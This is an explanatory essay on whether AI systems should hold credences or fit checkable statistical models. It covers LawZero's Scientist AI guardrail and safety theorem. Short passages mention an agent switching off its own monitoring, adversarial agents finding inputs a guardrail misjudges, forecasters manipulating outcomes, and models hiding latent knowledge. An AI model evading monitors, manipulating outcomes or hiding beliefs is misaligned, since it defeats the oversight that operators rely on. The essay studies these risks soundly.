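# Should AI systems hold credences or fit models that can be checked against data?

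## What a credence is and what a checkable model is

AI systems that forecast, diagnose faults or plan ahead rarely have all the facts, and engineers can build them to handle this in two broad ways. The first is to give the system credences, which are degrees of belief in propositions, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. A system with a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow treats rain as four times as likely as a dry day, and it revises that credence by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. The second is to have the system fit an explicit statistical model, a mathematical account of how the data might have come about, and test whether the real data look like something the model would produce.

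The idea of a credence belongs mainly to philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms for credences. At any one time, they should obey the laws of probability. When new evidence rules out some possibilities, the credences in those possibilities should drop to zero, and the rest should scale up by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The idea of a checkable model grew up in applied statistics. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2011) credit it to George Box and Donald Rubin, among others, and offer a philosophical account of the practice.

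This is easy to mistake for the old quarrel between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics. It is a different quarrel, because people often fit a checkable model by Bayes' rule, the same rule that updates credences. A small dataset makes the difference visible. A web service logs its failures on ten days:

0, 0, 1, 0, 9, 0, 0, 8, 1, 1

### Credences over two hypotheses

Suppose a monitoring system compares two hypotheses about this service. Under both, the number of failures in a day follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of 2 under the first and 5 under the second. The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. If the average is λ failures a day, the probability of exactly k failures in a day is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!.

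A system's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which it gives a probability above zero. Here there are two. The prior is the set of probabilities the system gives those hypotheses before it takes the data into account, in this case 0.5 each. The posterior is the set of probabilities it gives them afterwards.

Each day, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds for rate 2 over rate 5 by the ratio of the probabilities of that day's count under the two hypotheses. For a day with k failures, the k! cancels and the ratio is e^3 × (2/5)^k, or about 20.1 × 0.4^k. A day without failures therefore multiplies the odds for rate 2 by 20, a day with one failure multiplies them by 8, and a day with nine failures divides them by 190.

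| Day | Failures | Factor for rate 2 | Odds for rate 2 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.1 | 20 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 20.1 | 403 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.03 | 3,240 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 20.1 | 65,100 to 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.00527 | 343 to 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 20.1 | 6,880 to 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 20.1 | 138,000 to 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.0132 | 1,820 to 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.03 | 14,600 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.03 | 117,000 to 1 |

After ten days the system's credence in rate 2 is about 0.99999, which is the only correct answer given the two hypotheses.

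The system has become almost certain of rate 2, but both hypotheses fit these ten days badly. At an average of 2 failures a day, a day with eight or more has a probability of about 0.0011, and two such days in ten should happen roughly once in 19,000 ten-day stretches. Rate 2 wins because rate 5 fits far worse. Half the days had no failures, and at an average of 5 a day, the chance of five or more days without failures in ten is about three in a billion.

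The updating could not have revealed this, because the result does not depend on how the failures are spread over the days, which is the oddest thing about them. The ten factors multiply to e^30 × 0.4^20, where 30 depends only on the number of days and 20 is the total number of failures. A service that failed exactly twice every day would have produced the same 117,000 to 1.

### Fitting a model and checking it

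We can also treat the same data the other way, again assuming that failures are Poisson but allowing the rate to be any positive number. A convenient prior over rates is the Gamma(2, 1) distribution, which has a single hump, a mean of 2 and a long right tail. With a Gamma prior and Poisson data, Bayes' rule adds the total number of failures to the first number and the number of days to the second. The posterior is Gamma(22, 11). Its mean is 22/11 = 2, and 95% of its probability lies between rates of about 1.25 and 2.9.

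So far this is credence-style updating over a bigger space. The difference comes in the next step. A posterior predictive check compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model, and it goes like this:

1. Draw a rate at random from the posterior, Gamma(22, 11).
2. Simulate ten days of Poisson failures at that rate.
3. Compute a test statistic on the simulated days. A test statistic is a number computed from data, chosen to reveal a particular way in which the model may fail.
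4. Repeat a few thousand times, and see where the statistic for the real data falls among the simulated ones.

Steps 1 and 2 sample from the posterior predictive distribution, which is the model's distribution for new data, averaged over the posterior. If y is the real data and y_rep is a simulated replicate, this distribution is p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | λ) p(λ | y) dλ.

For failure counts, a natural statistic is the variance divided by the mean, since the two are equal in any Poisson distribution. The real data have a mean of 2, and their squared distances from it add up to 108, so the sample variance is 108/9 = 12 and the ratio is 6. In the simulated datasets, the ratio is around 1, mostly between 0.3 and 2.1. The model fails the check because fewer than one in 100,000 simulations produces a ratio of 6 or more.

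The model would have passed if the check had used a badly chosen statistic, such as the mean. Fitting sets the model's rate to match the real mean, so the mean of the simulated datasets exceeds it about half the time, and the fit looks excellent. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, gives a close parallel. It fits a Poisson model to counts with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, though a Poisson distribution with that mean would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The mean is at least as high as the real one in 49% of the simulated datasets, but the standard deviation is at least as high as the real one in none of them.

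The failed check counts against every Poisson rate at once, so widening the range of rates would not help. The model's hypothesis space contains infinitely many rates, compared with two in the earlier treatment, but it is still misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the process that produced the data. The check also suggests that the model is wrong because failures come in bursts, and it required no rival model.

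Once someone adds a rival hypothesis, ordinary updating can work again. One rival is the negative binomial distribution, a relative of the Poisson that allows for bursts. With mean 2 and variance 12, it makes these ten days of data about 130,000 times more probable than Poisson rate 2 does. That ratio is inflated, because the variance was chosen after looking at the data. Even so, a system that started with odds of only 1 to 1,000 for this hypothesis against rate 2 would have ended up favouring it by about 130 to 1, so the credences went wrong because of what the hypothesis space left out.

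One weakness of the check is that it used the same ten days for fitting and testing. Statisticians also disagree, as Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge, about whether such checks have enough power to catch bad models. One remedy is to test on held-out data, which is not used for fitting. The course notes *Model Checking* assume that no model is true and ask whether a model is good enough for the purpose of the analysis. A Poisson model might be good enough for estimating the yearly total of failures, but it would be a poor guide to how many engineers should be on call on the worst day of the month.

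### Coherent, calibrated and accurate

People praise probabilities for several different virtues, and a system can have one without the others.

A set of credences is coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives an example of incoherence in which a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to the evidence supporting a claim and, for the same case, 0.6 to the evidence failing to support it, although the two should sum to 1. The classic objection to such credences is that anyone who bets on them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at their own stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. Coherence concerns only how the numbers relate to each other, so an auditor can test it without knowing any of the right answers.

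A forecaster is calibrated if the claims it gives a 30% probability come true 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster good. The statistician Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that someone who forecast the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou note in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) that a forecaster can be calibrated over a whole benchmark but far off on part of it.

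Accuracy is closeness to the truth in each case, and measuring it requires a scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It codes an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and that number, so lower is better. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) uses an example with two forecasts that can be adapted to the web service. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.6 to at least five failures tomorrow and 0.9 to at least one, and exactly one failure occurs. The penalty is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for the first forecast and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the second, for a total of 0.37.

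The Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome because the unsquared distance can reward a forecaster for misreporting its probability. A forecaster whose real probability is 0.6 expects a Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if it reports 0.6, and a higher penalty of 0.2425 if it reports 0.65. Under the unsquared distance, the expected penalty is 0.48 for the honest report but only 0.47 for the exaggerated one. A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its actual probability. The Brier score is one of many such rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so accuracy is always relative to the chosen score.

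We can use the ten days to tell all these properties apart. Each morning, the four imaginary forecasters below answer both whether the service will fail at least once that day and whether the day will be free of failures. The service failed on five of the ten days, and two of the forecasters have advance warning of those days.

| Forecaster | Credence in a failure | Credence in no failure | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Mean Brier score |
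|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in Poisson rate 2 | 0.865 daily | 0.135 daily | yes | no | 0.383 |
| Always answers 0.5 | 0.5 daily | 0.5 daily | yes | yes | 0.250 |
| Uses its warning for one question only | 0.5 daily | 1 on quiet days, 0 on bad days | no | yes | 0.125 |
| Uses its warning timidly | 0.8 on bad days, 0.1 on quiet days | 0.2 on bad days, 0.9 on quiet days | yes | no | 0.025 |

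The most accurate forecaster in the table is badly calibrated: whenever it gives a failure a probability of 0.8, a failure follows. The forecaster that uses its warning for only one question is perfectly calibrated on both questions, yet its two answers never sum to 1. The hypothesis that won by 117,000 to 1 is perfectly coherent but does worse than a coin. The coin's calibration is also fragile, since all of the last three days had failures.

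The pattern follows from an old result that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Calibration measures how far the forecasts lie from the frequencies that followed them, and refinement measures how poorly the forecaster sorts the cases into groups with different outcomes. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove the same split for every proper scoring rule. The coin scores 0 on calibration and 0.25 on refinement, because it puts all the days in one group. The believer in rate 2 sorts no better and has an additional penalty of 0.133 for miscalibration. The timid forecaster sorts perfectly, so its whole penalty of 0.025 is for miscalibration, which a simple correction of its numbers would remove.

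### What the dispute is about

Everybody in this debate can accept the arithmetic above. They part over what the 117,000 to 1 means.

On one reading, a credence is what the system believes based on evidence, and only more evidence, applied through Bayes' rule, should change it. Gelman and Shalizi describe this as the usual story about Bayesian inference, in which anything outside the posterior is irrelevant, and they reject it. They treat the credence as a deduction from assumptions. If failures are Poisson with a rate of either 2 or 5, and the two rates were equally probable to begin with, then the odds are 117,000 to 1. These assumptions, including the prior, can be tested, and if they fail, the whole model can be discarded along with its posterior. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that the prior could be a report of belief, because most statisticians think their own models are false. Those statisticians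 would have to set their prior belief in the entire hypothesis space to 0, but the mathematics requires it to be 1.

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who makes a long series of forecasts, learning each outcome before making the next, must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The forecaster in the table who believes in rate 2 expects failures on 86% of days. If it is certain of that rate and sees failures on half of all days for a year, it must, by its own probabilities, attribute this to bad luck and still expect 86% from tomorrow on. Any doubt about the forecasts as a whole has to come from outside those probabilities. Dawid concluded that if a model's forecasts appear to be miscalibrated, "the whole model is discredited". A defender of credences can reply that a sensible system would never have been certain of rate 2, or even that failures follow a Poisson distribution,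 and that it should have started with a wider hypothesis space that included bursts.

One system can do both. The monitoring system could use its posterior every day to decide how many engineers to put on call, run the variance check once a week, and stop relying on the posterior when the check fails. Current research systems tend to emphasise one approach or the other. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) keeps a posterior over candidate programs and uses it to choose the next experiment, while its baseline, an older method, proposes a model, fits it, criticises it and revises it. *auto-psych* (2026) automates the modelling of human behaviour, using an AI agent that only looks for statistics of the human data that the current best model fails to reproduce and is instructed not to propose a replacement.

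## The case for AI systems that hold credences

Using Bayes' rule, the monitoring system became almost certain of a hypothesis that fits its ten days of data badly. People who want AI systems to hold credences attribute this to the two hypotheses and still accept the rule. Their oldest reason for keeping it is that if a system's credences break the laws of probability, anyone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on.

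### Bets, preferences and accuracy

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched this argument in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved it in the 1930s. Both treated a credence as a fair price. A system with credence p in an event will pay or accept p dollars for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens.

Let p be the system's credence that the web service will fail tomorrow, and q its credence that it won't. For these two events, the Dutch book theorem is that somebody can build a Dutch book against the system if and only if p or q is negative or they don't sum to 1.

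Suppose a system has credence p in a claim and q in its negation, and will buy or sell a $1 ticket on each at those prices. If p + q is more than 1, a bookmaker sells the system both tickets. Exactly one of them pays out, so the system loses p + q − 1 dollars. With credences of 0.7 and 0.6, it pays $1.30 and gets $1 back. If p + q is less than 1, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the system for less than the dollar the system will owe. If p + q is 1 but one credence is negative, the other is above 1, so the system will pay more than $1 for a ticket that returns at most $1.

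Conversely, suppose p and q are at least 0 and sum to 1. Let the system hold s tickets on a failure and t tickets on no failure, with negative numbers for tickets it has sold. It has paid sp + tq. If the service fails, the system's net gain is s − sp − tq = q(s − t). If the service doesn't fail, the gain is p(t − s). Since s − t and t − s can't both be negative, the system can't lose money in both cases.

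In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.5 that an alarm will sound tonight and 0.8 that a failure will follow tomorrow if it does, but on hearing the alarm would actually move to only 0.6 for the failure. A bookmaker who knows this sells the system a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the failure happens, with a refund if the alarm stays silent. If the alarm sounds, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 60 cents. The system therefore loses 20 cents if the alarm sounds and breaks even if it doesn't. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also sells it, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the alarm sounds. The system then loses 10 cents either way. It would avoid this loss by moving to 0.8 on hearing the alarm, as Bayes' rule requires.

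An AI system could simply refuse to bet. Ramsey's answer was that acting is already betting: someone who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. The American statistician Leonard Savage got rid of the bookmaker altogether in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act fixes an outcome for every possible state of the world, and set seven postulates for them. One is that the agent can rank any two acts and never ranks them in a circle. Another is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, those states should make no difference to which act the agent prefers. From the seven he proved that there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function u up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when

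Σ P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s (strictly it is an integral, because Savage's postulates need infinitely many states).

An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's postulates acts as though it had credences, whether or not its designers programmed any into it. People often break the postulates, though. In a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies a credence in black below 1/3, and the second implies one above 1/3. Savage's followers call this a mistake, while others call it sensible caution about unknown odds. A designer who wants that caution in an AI system has to give up the sure-thing principle.

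Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the forecaster who believed in rate 2 was coherent and still did worse than a coin. But an incoherent system could always have been more accurate with coherent credences. The earlier credences of 0.7 and 0.6 have a total Brier penalty of 0.45 if the service fails and 0.65 if it doesn't. The coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 has lower penalties in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. De Finetti showed that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that does better whatever happens, and Predd and colleagues extended the result to a wide family of proper scoring rules.

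### Questions without a track record

Credences can cover questions that frequencies can't. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that develops a credence-based AI design, gives a toy example in which the system assigns a probability of 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Weather records from earlier Januaries could supply a frequency for that question. No such record exists for whether a newly designed AI agent will try to switch off its own monitoring next month, and people could argue at length about which past cases are similar enough to count. A system can form a credence right away from theory, analogy and testimony, without first settling that argument as it would need to do to calculate a frequency.

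The drawback is that a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a credence was right. Even if it rains in Montreal that day, 0.05 may have been the right number. A defender would answer that somebody has to decide about the agent anyway, and that people can still score a large batch of such credences against the outcomes.

Credences also make it possible to calculate what information is worth before buying it. Suppose the operators of the web service have a new release that earns $100,000 if it works and costs $400,000 if it contains a serious bug, and their credence in a bug is 0.3. Releasing it has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, in thousands of dollars, so they should hold it back and get 0. Now suppose they can buy a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there is a bug. If they release only after a pass, they expect 0.63 × 100 − 0.03 × 400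 = 51, so the test is worth up to $51,000. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will update by Bayes' rule.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, said in a spring 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that a good probabilistic predictor can also estimate how much a proposed experiment would help to tell two theories apart.

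### Where the prior comes from

If the operators had started with a credence of 0.05 that there was a bug, the same test would be worth only $8,500. Both starting credences are coherent, which is why critics call the prior arbitrary.

The usual reply is that evidence outweighs the prior. A monitoring system that started at 1,000 to 1 against rate 2 would still have finished the ten days at 117 to 1 in favour of it. This works only if the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero.

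Another reply is to choose the prior by a general rule. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests writing each hypothesis as a computer program and giving it a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. The lengths depend on the programming language, but switching between general-purpose languages changes them by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two. Enough data will overcome that difference, but when data is scarce, the choice of language can determine the answer.

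Bengio points out that several causal models can fit even infinite observational data equally well. If "A causes B" and "B causes A" imply the same correlations, passive observation never changes the prior odds between them. He takes this as a reason to hold a posterior over models. Ordinary training tends to settle on one model, which can give confident but wrong predictions about what an action would do, whereas a posterior assigns probability to both.

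### Coherence on a finite computer

A coherent system must give probability 1 to every logical truth, including theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for the computer to finish. It must give either 0 or 1 to the claim that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. No finite machine can do this, and today's language models are incoherent on much easier questions. The laws of probability don't distinguish excusable failures from silly ones. Doubting a hard theorem violates them, and so does giving probability 0.7 to rain and 0.6 to no rain.

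*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for credences that a finite machine can meet. It treats the system's credences as prices in a market for mathematical statements. Every day the system publishes prices between 0 and 1, and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time and whose orders vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. The credences meet the standard if no trader exploits the market.

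This demand is weaker than immunity to Dutch books, since the prices on any given day may be incoherent, but it is still strong. Suppose someone can quickly write out an endless list of provable statements whose proofs take a very long time to find. A trader who kept buying shares in them below 99 cents would make at least a cent on each as the proofs arrived. The system can only prevent this by learning to price the statements near 1 about as fast as someone can write them down, long before the proofs arrive. For digits of π that no fast strategy can predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" has to settle near 0.1. In the limit, the prices become fully coherent.

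Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It merges the traders into a single trader with a limited budget and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and they offer no practical bound on how long the prices take to become good. It also doesn't set prices by updating a prior with Bayes' rule. A defender of credences therefore has a definition of good credences for limited machines and a proof that they exist, but has to give up exact Bayesian updating as the way to produce them.

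### Refusing actions that might cause harm

To get around the limits of computation, Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior and using it first for caution. His essay says an AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would do major harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this rule into a bound on the probability of harm.

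Write τ for a hypothesis, τ* for the true one and D for the data. By Bayes' rule,

1 / P(τ* | D) = Σ P(τ) P(D | τ) / [P(τ*) P(D | τ*)],

summing over all τ. Averaged over the datasets that the true hypothesis would generate, each ratio P(D | τ) / P(D | τ*) comes to at most 1, so the whole expression averages at most 1/P(τ*). A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth is at least δ P(τ*), and it follows that

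P(harm | τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D) P(harm | τ) / (δ P(τ*)).

The AI can compute the maximum without knowing which hypothesis is true. If the bound comes out low enough, the action is safe.

The guarantee is hard to apply because its right-hand side includes the prior probability of the truth, which nobody knows. Suppose that prior were 1 in 1,024 and δ were 5%. To keep the real chance of harm below 1%, the AI would have to refuse any action for which some hypothesis's posterior multiplied by its probability of harm exceeded about 1 in 2 million. If the truth took 30 bits to write instead of 10, the cut-off would be about 1 in 2 trillion. A realistic theory of the world takes far more than 30 bits, so the AI would refuse nearly everything. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on this line of work, asks whether anyone can enforce the condition behind such a guarantee without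 assuming what the guarantee was meant to establish.

### Scientist AI, step by step

Scientist AI is the most developed design for an AI system that holds credences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer path than the generalist agents that the leading companies are building. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) added the formal safety argument. The researchers worry that training a model to imitate people and then to win approval can give it goals that nobody chose.

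LawZero wants to begin by rewriting all of the training text to separate each claim from the fact that somebody made it. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems would be stated as plain facts. Everything else, even "Hello!", would be recorded as a "communication act" with its source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the rewritten text would say that the society's FAQ made this claim in 2025. That record is true, but whether the Earth is accelerating upward remains an open question for the system.

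Most of the plain facts would be about mathematics, code and science, where few people need help telling what is true from what is merely claimed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these facts are mainly meant to teach the network the form of a factual statement, so that people can later use the same form to ask about politics or psychology. Bengio and colleagues assume, subject to testing, that the form keeps its meaning on those subjects.

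The next step is to train the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A language model's built-in probabilities, by contrast, are for how a text continues. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior under a broad prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. The training objective must reach its minimum only at that posterior.

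The Predictor's training must also meet a condition called consequence-invariance, which means that no part of the training signal may depend on what happens after somebody uses the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup correctly and can do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Reinforcement learning on future forecasting success would reward this kind of manipulation. The Predictor instead learns only from a fixed set of past data, though later observations can go into the data for the next model.

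Some forecasts change the outcome they predict, even if nobody intends this. Suppose that announcing a probability q of a bank run makes the real probability 0.1 + 0.8q. An announcement of 0.2 would be wrong because it would make the real probability 0.26. Only an announcement of 0.5 would be accurate. LawZero's Predictor handles this by treating the release of an answer as an event whose effects it can forecast. Sometimes several answers would each prove right if released, as with a forecast that could swing an election either way. Code outside the network then chooses between them by a rule that people can inspect.

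For harder questions, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the evidence. The Predictor assigns them probabilities and averages over them. Whenever the evidence includes somebody's claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. For example, suppose two blog posts report the same chemical spill, which had a prior probability of 0.2, and each blogger is three times as likely to report a spill if it happened as if it didn't. If the bloggers wrote independently, the odds of a spill rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. If one copied the other, the second post adds no evidence and the probability is 0.43. A system that gives copying a probability of 0.5 after seeing both posts averages the two results and answers 0.56. Similarly, a thousand people saying that the Earth is flat need not shift the answer much, because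 a shared false belief explains their statements better than a flat Earth does.

The last component is the guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code has the Predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the user gets only an abstention. Engineers could apply the same check to actions that another AI system proposes.

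The formal version compares the two harm probabilities by their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. The log-odds rise by about 3.7 both from 1% to 30% and from 1 in a million to 42 in a million, so a threshold low enough to stop the toxin answer would also stop answers that are almost certainly harmless. Setting the threshold means deciding how much usefulness to give up, which Bengio regards as a choice for society.

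### What the safety theorem needs

The theorem is about the chance that training produces a Predictor that does serious harm despite its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. They sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised, and C a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

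probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

The bound holds because, in each band, the dangerous share is at most R before training, and training multiplies it by at most C. The average share over bands can't exceed the largest share in any band, so it is at most C times R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

Nobody can compute R or C in practice, so the argument depends on reasons to think both are small. The case for a small R is that great harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction to let 100 users come to serious harm over 100 critical turns each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

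That number depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network often share a cause. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had learned a wrong criterion for harm to a patient, and that one mistake produced all 10,000 errors, R would be at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic mistake of this kind would make a Predictor dangerous, and assume that it is rare. R has to be small among networks with low loss, which are competent, so it doesn't help much that a randomly initialised network is too incompetent to carry out a harmful plan.

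Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect a small C. If training never rewards effects on the world, it does not directly select for the dangerous Predictors. Part of this argument has a proof. If future events are reshuffled in a way that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, the exact posterior gives the same answers as before, so it does not favour one future over another that the prior treats alike. In the paper's illustration, forecasts nudge a random walk left or right. A Predictor with this symmetry can't pull the walk towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. It could still hold the walk at 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection is therefore partial even in this toy example, and the paper concedes that outsiders could hardly verify the condition from a system's behaviour.

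The inequality formally needs only a finite C. A safe system in the real world needs a good deal more:

- The exact posterior has to be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that each pass the check could add up to a large risk.
- The prior and the data must not come from someone who designed them to steer the system.
- The posterior has to recognise the hazards. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, so a hazard missing from the data or the hypotheses could cause real harm without violating the bound.

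LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, acknowledges that the formal case rests on assumptions and leaves out deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on the Predictor. The paper also describes how researchers could prove it wrong, by training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not establish it.

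### What exists, and what critics doubt

LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026, LawZero plans to show its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. The safety paper gives requirements for the relabelling step but no finished algorithm.

In the spring, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment to 80,000 Hours. One is to train small models, with under 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to fine-tune a large existing model on the new objective and see whether deception falls as the fine-tuning continues. Fine-tuning would be far cheaper than training a large model from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. LawZero had already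 found it hard to measure whether capability holds up, since most of the open-weight models it tried did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reports that some critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory, and to arrive too late to matter. In response, Bengio proposes releasing a rough guardrail early, which might allow more time to develop the full version. He also expects better reasoning to make Scientist AI more capable than ordinary models of the same size, but there is no evidence for this yet.

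*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* contains a more basic objection, that a system can't learn causes without acting, however much data it has. This is too strong, because anyone can learn about causes by reading the records of a randomised drug trial, and LawZero's dataset can include what other people and machines did and what happened next. The objection is stronger where nobody has run the experiment, because the choice between causal models that fit the data equally well then depends on the prior. LawZero proposes to have separate code choose experiments and the guardrail check them for harm.

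The same critique includes the worry that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The Predictor only rates statements, so it wouldn't generate a plan itself, but a short program could feed it thousands of plans and pick the one it rates most likely to succeed. Bengio doesn't dispute this. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero now intends to build agents this way and that he believes similar mathematics will keep them safe, though the published theorem doesn't cover such agents.

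The credences a system states may not be the ones that matter inside the network, because a model can internally represent something that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. LawZero's partial solution is to make the Predictor reason through explicit sentences, which people can inspect and which the training objective penalises for inconsistency. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claimed that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The safety paper includes the caveat that beliefs never put into words could remain hidden.

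These problems are harder for the planned first product. Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent is "hopeless", because a clever enough agent will find inputs that the guardrail misjudges. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's weak spots, but LawZero can't do that with another company's agent.

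Missing hypotheses raise the same difficulty. Bengio considers them the most serious kind of error in an approximate posterior, because sampling from the network won't reveal a hypothesis to which it gives almost no probability. In his original plan, one posterior would both propose actions and vet them, so a mechanism missing from the vetting would also be missing from the proposals. But an agent built separately could act through a mechanism missing from the guardrail's hypotheses. The remaining safeguard in his essay is to include every theory in the scientific literature among the system's hypotheses, so that it would miss only what human scientists had also missed.

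## The case for models that can be rejected by data

Statisticians who favour checkable models expect to miss something however many theories they include. They rely on posterior predictive checks to find out when they have, because these checks don't require anyone to have thought of the right theory first.

Gelman and Shalizi approach model checking from social science, where, they say, everyone agrees that all the models in use are false, and a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them. In *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, Gelman (2011) recalls hearing poster presenters at a 1991 Bayesian conference call such checks illegitimate because, they said, a model expressing someone's subjective beliefs was not open to testing.

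### Why the model itself gets no probability

Someone who believes in credences would give each candidate model a probability and use the data to decide between the models. Gelman and Shalizi don't trust those probabilities, partly for a technical reason that a small calculation shows.

Suppose a single measurement y has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, and the prior for the true value θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation A. If y = 3, the posterior mean of θ is 3A²/(A² + 1). That is 2.9997 when A is 100 and 2.999997 when A is 1,000, so the choice between them barely affects the estimate of θ. But the model's probability density for the measurement is about 1/(A√(2π)), so changing A from 100 to 1,000 cuts the model's odds relative to any rival by a factor of about ten.

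A defender of credences can answer that the vaguer prior predicted the measurement less sharply and deserves the penalty. That seems right if A expresses a considered belief, but if the analyst picked A only because it was comfortably large, the odds between models depend on a number that nobody thought about.

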